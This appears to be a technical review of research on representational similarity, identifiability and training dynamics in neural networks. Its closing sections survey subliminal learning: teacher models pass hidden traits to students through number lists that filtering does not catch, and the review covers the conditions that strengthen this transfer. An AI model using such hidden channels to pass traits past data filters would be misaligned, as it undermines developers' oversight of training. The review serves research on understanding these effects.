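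For whole linear networks, Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions most robust to weight noise minimise ‖W1X‖² + ‖W2‖², where the columns of X are the training inputs. (The noise variances of the two layers are scaled to simplify the formula.) These solutions can still differ by a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer, but they all have the same hidden-layer Gram matrix, which is the positive semidefinite square root of the outputs' Gram matrix. The outputs on the training data therefore determine the hidden layer's geometry.

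Simulations with ReLU networks were consistent with this. Braun and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST from small random weights, which produced task-specific representations. They then changed one network until its activations on 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while its predicted class for every training image stayed the same. The output values could still change, so this did not preserve the full function. But changes that preserved the function exactly, such as adding neurons with zero readout weights, also removed the task structure from the Gram matrix. These modified networks lost accuracy faster when noise was added to their weights. Duplicating neurons did less harm than rescaling them or adding unused ones, because the noise in the copies partly averages out.

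The theory does not model training, so it does not show that gradient descent tends to find robust solutions. Braun and colleagues suggest that explicit or implicit pressure towards small weights could have a similar effect. Given their result, similar representations in two trained networks are evidence that training favoured the same kind of solution in both, as well as evidence that the networks compute the same function.

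### Essential and auxiliary neurons

Theiss and colleagues begin their study of nonlinear networks with XOR, the task of outputting 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Gradient descent from random starting weights found six different ReLU networks with two hidden neurons that solve it. They form two families, and the Gram matrices of networks from opposite families are nearly uncorrelated. The families agree on the four XOR inputs but compute different functions elsewhere, so this result does not yet show that the same function can have different representations. Theiss and colleagues also built wider networks that compute exactly the function of one of the six, and these can still have nearly uncorrelated Gram matrices.

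The Gram matrix is a sum with one term for each neuron. If vⱼ lists neuron j's activations on the probe inputs, then

Gram matrix = Σ vⱼvⱼᵀ

Theiss and colleagues prove that the parameter symmetries they study, which include reordering, rescaling and several kinds of redundancy, change this sum in only three ways, alone or combined. Adding neurons whose effects on the output are zero or cancel adds a term for each new neuron. Duplicating a neuron multiplies its term by a whole number. Scaling a ReLU neuron by c multiplies its term by c².

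They group ReLU neurons whose kinks lie in the same place, to separate the part of the sum that the function requires. A group is essential if its neurons together give the function a kink there. Every network in the orbit must keep at least one neuron from each essential group. Neurons outside essential groups are auxiliary. Both of A's neurons have their kink at zero, where the slope of A's function jumps from −1 to 2, so they belong to an essential group. D has the same two neurons, but their kinks cancel, so the same activations are essential in A and auxiliary in D.

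Theiss and colleagues compare two Gram matrices by the correlation between their off-diagonal entries. One can make a network resemble any other ReLU network on this measure by adding the other network's neurons, arranging their readouts to cancel so that the output doesn't change, and scaling up their activations until they dominate the Gram matrix. The correlation can then get arbitrarily close to 1, even though the two networks compute different functions.

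Under a further condition, every orbit contains networks whose correlation with any given reference geometry, including one measured in a brain, is arbitrarily close to 1 or to −1. The condition is that appending a 1 to each of the P probe inputs gives linearly independent vectors, which requires P to be at most one more than the number of input dimensions, or 785 for MNIST images. A sufficient width is the smallest width in the orbit plus P(P − 1)/2 − 1, which for 100 probe images means 4,949 extra neurons. At smaller widths, the range of possible scores grows with each added neuron until it reaches its maximum.

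### When the smallest weights fix the geometry

The extreme constructions need large activations that contribute nothing to the output, so requiring the weights to be as small as possible rules these constructions out. Theiss and colleagues consider the networks in an orbit that have the smallest sum of squared weights, and A again shows the effect.

To compute A's function, a network must have w1·a1 = 2 for its first neuron and −w2·a2 = 1 for its second. The sum of squared weights is smallest when each neuron's incoming and readout weights have the same absolute value, which gives (√2, −1, √2, 1) and a sum of 6, compared with 7 for A and about 102 for C. In this network's Gram matrix, the ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) terms have coefficients 2 and 1. These are the sizes of the function's two slopes, so the geometry shows how much each neuron contributes to the output.

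For larger ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the smallest-weight solutions all have the same Gram matrix if two conditions hold:

- The essential neurons alone can reproduce the whole function at the given width. D fails this condition, because it has no essential neurons but its function is not zero.
- Each essential group has a matrix formed from its combined readout and the direction of its incoming weights and bias, and these matrices are linearly independent. With one input and one output, this allows at most two kinks. It is a sufficient condition, so the geometry may be unique in other cases too.

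All six XOR solutions meet both conditions. The function each one computes has a unique smallest-weight geometry, which stays the same when the network becomes wider.

Weight decay with plain gradient descent penalises the sum of squared weights, so it favours these solutions, but training may not reach the minimum. The uniqueness result does not apply directly to language models trained with AdamW, because AdamW limits individual weights instead and because these models have many layers.

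### When the output probabilities determine the final embedding

Networks with many outputs leave less freedom in their last layer. Consider a language model or classifier with a final activation vector h(x), its embedding of the input, and an unembedding vector u_y for each token or class y. A softmax of the inner products h(x)ᵀu_y gives the probabilities. As Park, Choe and Veitch noted, an invertible change of h can cancel against a matching change of the unembeddings. The linear identifiability theorem states the reverse: under a diversity condition, two models of this kind with the same probabilities on every input can differ only by such a change. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, restate this theorem from earlier research by Roeder and others. The argument is short:

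1. Pick a reference token y₀. The softmax denominator cancels in the ratio of two probabilities, so ln p(y | x) − ln p(y₀ | x) = h(x)ᵀ(u_y − u_y₀).
2. If h has d entries, choose d tokens whose differences u_y − u_y₀ are linearly independent, and make these differences the columns of a matrix L. The vector Lᵀh(x) then lists the log-ratios for those tokens.
3. A second model with the same probabilities has the same log-ratios, so Lᵀh(x) = L′ᵀh′(x).
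4. L is invertible, so h(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀh′(x). The matrix is the same for every input x.

The diversity condition requires the differences between unembeddings and the differences between embeddings to each span all d dimensions. This is possible only if there are more tokens or classes than dimensions. GPT-2 Small easily has enough tokens, with about 50,000 for 768 dimensions, but an image classifier with ten classes and hundreds of final neurons has too few classes.

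Even for A, two classes are too few to determine the representation up to a linear map. Suppose A's output is the logit of a yes-or-no classifier. Another model could have A's output as its first activation and any function of x as its second, with a readout that uses only the first. It would give the same probabilities as A, but in general no linear map would turn A's activations into the other model's.

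The theorem allows the two models to have completely different architectures before the final embedding, but the embeddings must have the same width. It does not apply to earlier layers, so it does not support the idea that models with equal outputs go through the same internal steps. Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of intermediate representations as an open problem.

### Nearly equal probabilities

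Two separately trained models never have exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small average KL divergence between two models' outputs does not imply that their embeddings are nearly linearly related. In their construction, all unembedding vectors have the same length ρ but point in different directions, and the embeddings for each class lie closest to its unembedding vector. The second model has the classes in a different arrangement, so that neighbours in the first model are far apart in the second. As ρ grows, both models become almost certain of the same class on every input, so the KL divergence approaches zero while the embeddings stay the same.

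| Length ρ of the unembeddings | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation of the embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The identifiability argument uses the log-ratios of all the chosen tokens, including very unlikely ones, whereas the KL divergence weights each token by its probability. For example, suppose one model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9999, "dog" 0.00009 and "ship" 0.00001, and another model swaps the probabilities of "dog" and "ship". The KL divergence is only 0.00018, but the log-probabilities of "dog" and "ship" each differ by 2.2. Making both tokens a thousand times less likely would reduce the KL divergence about a thousandfold but leave the log-probability differences unchanged.

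Nielsen and colleagues looked for the same rearrangement in trained models. They trained ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional embeddings so that they could plot them. Images of trucks lay between those of cars and ships in one run, and between those of cars and horses in another. The two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation of their embeddings was only 0.55.

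This is good evidence that similar performance does not imply similar representations. But the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so their functions were too different for this to be an example of nearly equal functions with different representations. Ten classes also have very little room in two dimensions, which may make rearrangements more likely than in an ordinary classifier.

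Wider networks may learn more similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues found this on an artificial task with points in a plane, where they trained networks with hidden layers of 16 to 256 neurons from twenty random starts each and kept those with an accuracy above 90%. The wider networks' output distributions were also closer under a new distance, which gives unlikely classes enough weight that a small distance guarantees similar representations.

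### Logit distance and lost concepts

A follow-up gives a simpler distance with a similar guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, centre each model's logits so that they sum to zero, and define

d² = E[ ‖z(x) − z′(x)‖² ]

where z(x) and z′(x) are the logit vectors of the two models. In the example with the cat, this distance is 3.1, however unlikely the other two classes are. If the embeddings have m dimensions and μ is the variance of the logits in the weakest of the m principal directions in which they vary, then

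mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(mμ)

A small logit distance thus guarantees nearly linearly related embeddings, provided the logits vary enough in all m directions. The KL divergence can also give a guarantee if every probability in both models is at least τ, because then

d² ≤ (4(ln τ)²/τ) · KL

This bound is too weak to be useful for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million.

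The difference matters for distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Developers usually minimise the KL divergence between the two models' output distributions. Nielsen and colleagues compared this with minimising the absolute or squared differences between logits. One of their datasets, SUB, contains artificial images of birds, each labelled with one of 33 classes and one of 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest. They trained the teacher on both kinds of label, then tested whether a linear classifier could recover the attribute from each student's embedding.

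| Model | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy on attributes | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.03 on the attributes, so the KL student had lost almost all linearly readable attribute information. Class accuracy would not have revealed this loss, because the student classified birds slightly better than the teacher. Logit matching preserved most but not all of the information, even though the canonical correlation was close to 1.

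On SUB, the students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so some of their advantage may come from easier optimisation. Matching the logits of unlikely classes can also teach a student noise if the teacher's values for them are meaningless. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested the method on language models.

### Do large models converge?

In 2024, Huh and others proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their architectures, objectives and types of data differ. Part of their evidence came from pairs of images and captions. For each pair, they found the k nearest neighbours of the image in a vision model and of the caption in a language model. The two sets overlapped more when the models were more capable.

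A vision model and a language model have different inputs and outputs, so they do not compute the same function. Any convergence between their representations would need another cause, such as common structure in their data or a common preference in training. One proposed explanation is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so capable models are forced to become alike. Theiss and colleagues object that models usually get larger as their tasks get harder, and that extra width increases the number of representations compatible with a function.

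*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that model size inflated many of the similarity scores. When there are few inputs, wider layers raise CKA even for unrelated representations. Depth adds another bias, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the highest score tends to be larger for deeper models by chance alone.

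To correct for both effects, they repeatedly shuffled which caption belongs to which image and recalculated the highest score. If c is a threshold that chance scores rarely exceed, a score s on a scale with a maximum of 1 becomes

calibrated score = max(0, s − c)/(1 − c)

After this correction, CKA and other measures based on all pairs of inputs largely stopped rising with model size. The overlap between nearest neighbours still rose with model size. The overlap expected by chance is low, about 1% for ten neighbours among a thousand inputs. The distances to those neighbours did not converge across models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are close to each other.

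*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that kept their trend differ from the others both in scale and in what they compare. Neighbour overlap compares relations between inputs, while CKA compares the sizes of distances or inner products. The paper also looked at a global relation, the minimum spanning tree, which links all the inputs using the smallest total distance. It found that these trees become increasingly similar across models.

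Neighbour overlap compares relations between inputs, while CKA compares the sizes of distances or inner products. The paper also examined a global relation, the minimum spanning tree, which links all the inputs with the smallest total distance, and found that this tree is increasingly similar across models.

*From Plato to Aristotle* disputes parts of both studies. In the pairs of vision and language models it examined, about 88% of the links shared by two trees joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the agreement between the trees is mostly local agreement. It also found that the correction for taking the highest score over all layers can itself remove a trend. For the LLaMA-1 models, calibration turned a positive trend with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When it compared fixed layers, halfway through the models or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign.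 Whether the overall geometry converges is therefore still an open question.

Another dispute concerns the number of inputs. A 2026 study by Koepke and others found that neighbour overlap falls sharply on larger evaluation sets, and concluded that models share only coarse structure. But a test that always compares the ten nearest neighbours covers the nearest 1% of a set of 1,000 inputs and only the nearest 0.01% of a set of 100,000. *From Plato to Aristotle* found that the overlap stays nearly stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the set. Two models can therefore have similar broad neighbourhoods even when an input's closest few neighbours differ between them.

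The similarity between trained models should also be compared with the similarity between untrained ones. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports an average CKA of 0.864 between randomly initialised models and 0.612 between trained ones. It concludes that learning makes representations less alike, and that much of the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data. A few high-variance directions can dominate CKA, so other measures may not show the same drop. But the result shows that a CKA of 0.6 is not by itself evidence that training made two models' representations more alike.

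*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", while noting that researchers disagree about what the models converge to. That judgement is too strong if the claim is that models converge to a single shared representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that this claim cannot be assessed without specifying which differences between representations count as irrelevant. If all linear maps are allowed, as in canonical correlation analysis, almost any two wide layers can look equivalent on a small sample. If only changes that preserve distances are allowed, models of different kinds will generally not count as equivalent. The evidence is strongest that models increasingly represent the same inputs as neighbours, which is compatible with large differences in geometry and function.

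### What a shared representation guarantees

A and D have identical hidden activations but different functions, so the same representation does not imply the same function. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, but given A and D, the theorem can hold only under a different definition of functional similarity.

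Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar for a task if they contain the same information about the correct answer, and representationally similar if they contain the same information about the input. If the correct answer is a function of the input, representational similarity therefore implies functional similarity.

Their definition of functional similarity depends on what an ideal readout could compute from a layer, not on the readout the network actually has. By this definition A and D are functionally similar, because a new readout could compute either function from their shared activations. Their definition of representational similarity is also very permissive. One can recover x exactly from the hidden layer of any of the four small networks, so all four count as representationally similar. Even a scrambled copy of the input would count if some function could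 unscramble it.

To make the definitions more practical, Almudévar and Ortega limit the readouts and translations to a chosen family, such as linear maps. Usable information is the information that such a family can extract. The guarantee still holds if applying two maps from the family in succession always gives another map in the family. For example, if a matrix S turns the first network's activations into the second's, then applying S followed by any linear readout of the second network gives a linear readout of the first. Stitching measures this kind of similarity, but it needs to be tested in both directions, since one layer may contain information that the other has lost.

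They tested these relations with 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers. They counted two layers as functionally similar if stitching in each direction kept more than 95% of the receiving network's accuracy. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the probability of functional similarity. But many pairs with low representational similarity were functionally similar too, because a task may need only a small part of what a layer represents. On CIFAR-100, for instance, functional similarity was almost always at least as high for sorting images into 20 broad groups as for sorting them into the 100 original classes. All the comparisons were between networks of the same general type, and none involved transformers.

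## Following training in the three spaces

Training changes a network's weights, function and activations, but not necessarily by similar amounts. Benjamin and colleagues found that the ratio between function distance and weight distance changes during a single training run. The difference is more extreme in theoretical analyses of very wide networks, where training can change the function completely while each weight and activation barely changes.

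### Lazy training and feature learning

Take a network with n ReLU neurons and one input:

f(x) = s · Σ aᵢ·ReLU(wᵢx)

The constant s keeps the sum from growing with the width n. Suppose every wᵢ starts at 1, half of the readout weights start at 1 and the other half at −1, so f(1) = 0. The target for f(1) is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. With either of two common choices of s, one gradient step can reach the target exactly:

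- If s = 1/√n, the derivative of f(1) with respect to each weight is 1/√n or −1/√n. A step size of 1/2 changes each weight by 0.5/√n.
- If s = 1/n, each derivative is 1/n or −1/n. A step size of n/2 changes each weight by 0.5, whatever the width.

| One step with n = 10,000 | s = 1/√n | s = 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| Output f(1) | from 0 to 1 | from 0 to 1 |
| Change in each weight | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Each neuron's activation at x = 1 | from 1 to 1.005 or 0.995 | from 1 to 1.5 or 0.5 |
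| Distance the weight vector moves | 0.71 | 70.7 |
| That distance as a share of the vector's starting length | 0.5% | 50% |
| Change per weight and activation as n grows | shrinks like 1/√n | stays the same |

Researchers call the behaviour under s = 1/√n lazy training and the behaviour under s = 1/n feature learning. A lazy network can still learn because its many tiny weight changes all push the output in the same direction, so their effects add up.

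In deeper networks, small weight changes do not prove that training was lazy. The entries of a matrix between two hidden layers of width n have an initial size of about 1/√n. Under the feature-learning scaling, each entry changes by only about 1/n, which is negligible compared with its initial size when n is large. The activations still change substantially, because each neuron sums the effects of n such changes, and these changes are correlated with the incoming activations. Under the lazy scaling, each entry changes by about 1/n^1.5 and each activation by about 1/√n.

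The standard tool for analysing lazy training is the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = Σ ∂f(x)/∂θₖ · ∂f(x′)/∂θₖ, summed over all weights θₖ

This is the quantity that Toussaint called the functional metric in 2002. It received its present name in 2018 from Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler. For squared error, a small gradient step of size η changes the output at x by

−η Σ K(x, x′)·(f(x′) − y(x′)), summed over the training inputs x′

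Jacot and his co-authors proved that under the lazy scaling, the kernel of an infinitely wide network depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the initial weights, and stays constant during training. The function then follows a linear equation, and in continuous time the part of the error along a kernel eigenvector with eigenvalue λ decays as e^(−λt). The first-order approximation f(θ) + Jδ, which fails for large steps in small networks, becomes exact in this limit.

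In the example with 10,000 neurons, the lazy step raises K(1, 1) from 2 to 2.00005. Under the other scaling, the kernel multiplied by n (to account for the larger step size) rises from 2 to 2.5.

A constant kernel makes the whole course of training predictable, but it also means that the hidden layers learn no new features. After training, their activations are practically the same as in the randomly initialized network. Pre-training such a network on one task therefore could not make its hidden layers more useful for another.

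That is a strong reason to think that large language models are not lazy during pre-training, since their usefulness depends on reusing what they learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* found a lower average CKA between trained language models than between untrained ones, which also suggests that their training was not lazy. In the lazy limit, training would not change either model's Gram matrix, so it could not lower their CKA.

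Fine-tuning may come closer to the lazy case, because a pre-trained model often needs only a small change. Malladi and others reported in 2023 that fine-tuning a language model with prompts often follows the predictions of the kernel at its starting weights. The scale of the output and the learning rate, as well as width, affect how far the activations move, so a model's size alone does not determine whether its training is lazy.

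### Paths through function space

One can also follow training through a network's outputs, without looking at its weights or activations. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) recorded only the class probabilities that image classifiers gave during training. This let them compare networks of different architectures, which have no common parameter space.

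They trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, with different architectures, sizes, optimisers, learning rates, batch sizes, regularisation, data augmentation and starting weights. Saving each network at about 70 points gave 151,407 snapshots. For N images, they measured the distance between two snapshots p and q as

d(p, q) = −(1/N) Σ ln Σ √(pₙ(c)·qₙ(c))

where the inner sum runs over the classes c and the outer sum over the images n. This is the Bhattacharyya distance. The distance from a snapshot to the correct labels is half its cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers.

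To turn these distances into a map, Mao and colleagues used a method called InPCA:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of snapshots.
2. Centre the table of distances by removing its row and column means, and multiply it by −1/2.
3. Find the eigenvectors of this table and use those with the largest eigenvalues, ignoring sign, as coordinates.

Some eigenvalues are negative. Separation along the corresponding axes reduces the distance between two points, so snapshots with similar predictions can look far apart on the map.

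Three dimensions accounted for 76% of the structure in the table of distances and fifty accounted for 98%, although the full space of predictions on the 50,000 training images has 450,000 dimensions. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, three dimensions accounted for 84%. On CIFAR-10 test images they accounted for 63%, and the paths of different architectures were easier to tell apart.

Networks learn at different speeds, so comparing them after the same number of training steps would make identical paths look different. Mao and colleagues therefore compared snapshots at equal progress. They measured progress along the shortest path from predicting equal probabilities for all classes to predicting the correct labels, using the position of the point closest to each snapshot.

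Architecture separated the training paths most clearly, followed by the choice of optimiser and batch size. Weight decay, data augmentation and the random starting weights made only small differences on the training images. A larger residual network followed nearly the same path as a smaller one but moved along it faster. Networks that first learned random labels soon joined the usual path after switching to the correct ones.

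Some of this similarity comes from the task itself. Freshly initialised classifiers give nearly equal probabilities to all classes, and successful training ends near the correct labels, so most paths start and end near the same points. The 76% figure also depends most on the largest distances, which are mainly those between early and late snapshots. But networks could take different routes between the shared endpoints, and all the architectures took a route well away from the shortest path. Mao and colleagues suggest that this is because networks learn easy images before confusing ones. Shared endpoints are also a weaker explanation for the result on test images, since the networks finished with different test errors.

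Some snapshots lay away from the common path. Of those with very high loss, about 35% came from early training with large batches and about 55% from later training with Adam. The experiments covered only image classifiers. A low-dimensional set of predictions also does not imply a low-dimensional set of weights, because in a ReLU network each point on the map corresponds to infinitely many weight vectors through parameter symmetry alone.

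### Changing one row of GPT-2's training data

The opposite experiment makes the smallest practical change to training and measures its effect in each space. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch. In 24 of them, they replaced one row of text in one batch, at step 200 of 9,536. The other eight were unaltered twins, each with the same starting weights and data order as three of the altered runs. An altered run and its twin therefore had exactly the same weights until the replacement.

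The new row had 1,024 tokens, 194 of which formed one of three test passages: one about a person mentioned four times in the training data, one about an invented person, and one made of random characters. Fifty steps later, models that had seen the passage about the real person predicted it better, by 0.044 in loss, than models that had seen the one about the invented person. The latter models predicted the passage about the invented person better, by 0.039. Both advantages appeared for all eight starting points.

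By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect either advantage. For the invented person, the final test would probably have detected an effect of the original size, so the model had at least partly forgotten the passage. The final test for the real person could reliably detect only differences of 0.079 or more, so it could have missed the effect even if it had not shrunk.

The weights behaved quite differently from the loss on the passage. Fifty steps after the replacement, the weights in the runs with the invented person were only about 1.4 away from the twin's, but the distance reached 220 by the middle of training and 237 at the end. The other two passages produced almost the same distances, so the content of the new text did not affect them.

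This growth is further evidence against lazy training. In the lazy limit, the loss is convex in the weights, and gradient descent with a small enough step size never increases the distance between two runs on the same data. Here the distance grew about 170-fold after the runs had returned to identical data. The runs used AdamW rather than plain gradient descent, so the comparison is only suggestive.

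The table compares the final effect of the replacement with the effect of different starting weights and data order.

| Measure at the end of training | Altered run and its twin | Two twins with different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Weight distance | 235.0 | 532.9 |
| Loss barrier | 0.148 | 4.93 |
| CKA, by layer | 0.937 to 0.997 | 0.88 to 0.99 |
| Cosine between raw activations | 0.82 to 0.96 | about 0 |

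The replacement moved the weights 44.1% as far as a change of seed did, but produced a barrier only 3.0% as high. Speck and Shepard conclude that it moved the model within its basin but not out of it. They warn against using weight distance as a proxy for an example's influence, for instance when checking whether a model has unlearned something.

They call the distance between seeds inflated because it includes arbitrary differences in coordinates. An altered run and its twin share a starting point and therefore a neuron order, while runs from different seeds do not. The near-zero cosine and high CKA suggest that runs from different seeds have similar representations in different coordinates. Aligning those coordinates would reduce the distance between seeds (532.9) but not the distance between an altered run and its twin (235.0), so the ratio of 44.1% is a lower bound.

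Alignment would lower the barrier between seeds too, so the gap between the two percentages, a factor of about 15, is not necessarily a lower bound, as Speck and Shepard describe it. Theus and colleagues used alignment to reduce the barrier between two smaller GPT-2-style models from 4.35 to 0.41. A similar reduction here would raise the 3.0% to about 32%, and most of the gap could disappear. The qualitative result would still hold, since the altered runs have a low barrier without any alignment, but the factor of 15 partly depends on the coordinates used to compare the runs.

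### Subliminal learning

A shared starting point makes the weight distance between an altered GPT-2 run and its twin easier to interpret. It can also affect what one model learns from another, as in subliminal learning, which Cloud and others described in 2025. A teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, produces data that seem unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers. A student model trained on these data acquires the trait, even when the researchers first remove every list that contains anything but numbers.

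Cloud and others also proved a theorem about a teacher and student with the same starting weights. According to Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, it states that under suitable conditions, learning from the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher. For one small step and squared error, the argument is short:

1. The teacher starts at θ₀ and takes a gradient step δ = −ε∇L to lower its own loss L.
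2. On any set of inputs, its outputs change by approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of those outputs at θ₀.
3. The student also starts at θ₀. A gradient step of size η towards the teacher's new outputs changes its weights by ηJᵀJδ.
4. The inner product of the two changes is δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖², which is never negative.

Since δ points opposite to ∇L, the student's step changes L by −(η/ε)‖Jδ‖² to first order. The student therefore cannot get worse at the teacher's task, and it improves if the teacher's step had any first-order effect on the outputs the student copies. This holds even if the inputs are unrelated to the task.

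*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same argument through tangent kernels. Its networks have ordinary outputs for classifying digits and extra "ghost" outputs that have no task. The teacher learns to classify digits, and the student learns only to copy the teacher's ghost outputs on random noise. The student still classifies digits much better than chance, because the ordinary and ghost outputs share the same hidden layers. The paper shows that the number of ghost outputs limits how many independent directions of the teacher's change can reach the student.

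A single neuron shows why the starting weights matter. A's first neuron has w = 1 and task readout a = 2, and we add an extra readout b = 1. At x = 1, the task output is 2 and the extra output is 1. Training this neuron, the teacher, on the task with the step used earlier gives w = 1.2 and a = 2.1, so its task output rises to 2.52. Its extra output also rises, to 1.2, although b has not changed. Three students then take one gradient step to match only the extra output. Each starts with the teacher's original function on both outputs and uses the step size that should close the gap to first order.

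| Student | Starting weights (w; a; b) | Extra output | Task output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights as the teacher had | 1; 2; 1 | from 1 to 1.21 | from 2 to 2.20 |
| Neuron rescaled | 10; 0.2; 0.1 | from 1 to 1.20 | from 2 to 2.00 |
| Two neurons instead of one | (1, 1); (3, −1); (−1, 2) | from 1 to 1.20 | from 2 to 1.86 |

All three students learn the extra output, but only the one with the teacher's starting weights moves towards the teacher on the task. The rescaled student learns almost entirely by changing b, which does not affect the task output. In the two-neuron student, the changes that raise the extra output lower the task output. What the students learn about the task therefore depends on their starting weights, even though they all computed the same function before training.

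The requirement is slightly weaker than identical weights. It is enough that the same change in the copied outputs leads to the same change in the other outputs in both networks. For example, a student with the teacher's neurons in a different order would learn just as much, because reordering the neurons before or after a gradient step gives the same result.

The theorem covers small steps, and long training can break its assumptions. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, found that students first did better as the teacher moved further from the shared start, because there was more to learn. They did worse once the teacher had moved too far for the first-order approximation to hold. Transfer also depended on which outputs the student copied. When a student could copy only the teacher's digit classifications, convolutional networks passed on almost nothing about a hidden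 error in a clothing task, while a narrow MLP passed on about 41% of it. (The paper's quantum networks passed on 95%.)

### Subliminal learning in activations

The theorem does not literally apply to many language-model experiments, because the teacher is the base model with a system prompt such as "You love cats" and has taken no gradient step. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in representation space in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a vector added to a model's residual stream to change its behaviour. They computed the average shift that the teacher's prompt causes in the residual stream, and found that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's stream in a similar direction.

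Interventions supported a causal role for this direction. Removing the direction from the teacher while the teacher generated the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer, and undoing the shift in the trained student removed more than half of the trait. Across 16 animals, students tended to acquire the traits that the steering vector could induce directly. Blank and colleagues do not claim that one vector explains the whole effect.

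*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports a different result for prompted teachers. The students' activations matched a steering vector only if the teacher had been steered with that vector. The two papers used different vectors, which may explain the conflict. Blank and colleagues measured the shift caused by the trait prompt, while Hadley and Gultepe measured what distinguishes a request to talk about one animal from requests about others. A student could imitate the effect of the prompt without moving towards the model's general representation of the animal.

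### Is a shared starting point necessary?

The theorem shows that, under its assumptions, shared starting weights are sufficient for some transfer. It does not show that they are necessary, though several papers claim this. Li and colleagues call shared initialisation a strict prerequisite in their digit experiments. Blank and colleagues argue that transfer fails between models because each model represents concepts in its own directions.

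Hadley and Gultepe argue that the trait is transmitted through arbitrary connections in the weights, which only models with the same starting weights would share. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. This is good evidence that shared arbitrary structure helps, but the experiment did not test whether transfer can happen without it.

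Tang and colleagues tested this with pairs of small language models that differed in one or more aspects of pre-training. They retrained some of the models after finding that published models meant to differ in their starting weights did not. They fine-tuned each teacher to prefer an animal, trained students on numbers it generated, and compared the students with controls trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students had a stronger preference than every control, and the median gain among those students.

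| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
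| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, far more students exceeded all the controls than chance would produce, so transfer does not require a shared start. But a shared start makes a large difference in Pythia. The medians overstate the typical effect because they leave out the students that did not exceed the controls. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to come after long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

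The numbers may carry more than one kind of signal, which would reconcile the results. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number appeared. When the same model served as teacher and student, these sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Separately trained models may have learned some of the same associations between numbers and words, in which case a frequency signal could work across models, while signals that depend on one model's particular weights would not.

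Tang and colleagues also trained students directly on the teacher's next-token probabilities. Transfer was then common between different models, and sharing a starting point with the teacher gave no consistent advantage. This is weaker evidence for a hidden channel, because the probabilities include that of the animal's name. When the researchers removed animal names from the loss, almost no transfer remained from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one.

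### Low-rank adapters and optimisers

Researchers have also disagreed about which training methods allow subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students on 10,000 number lists with LoRA adapters of different ranks. A higher rank lets the adapter change each weight matrix in more independent directions. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning, and concluded that language models need an adaptive optimiser such as Adam for subliminal learning. In their runs with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a few adapter weights had such large gradients that they obscured the weak signal from the teacher.

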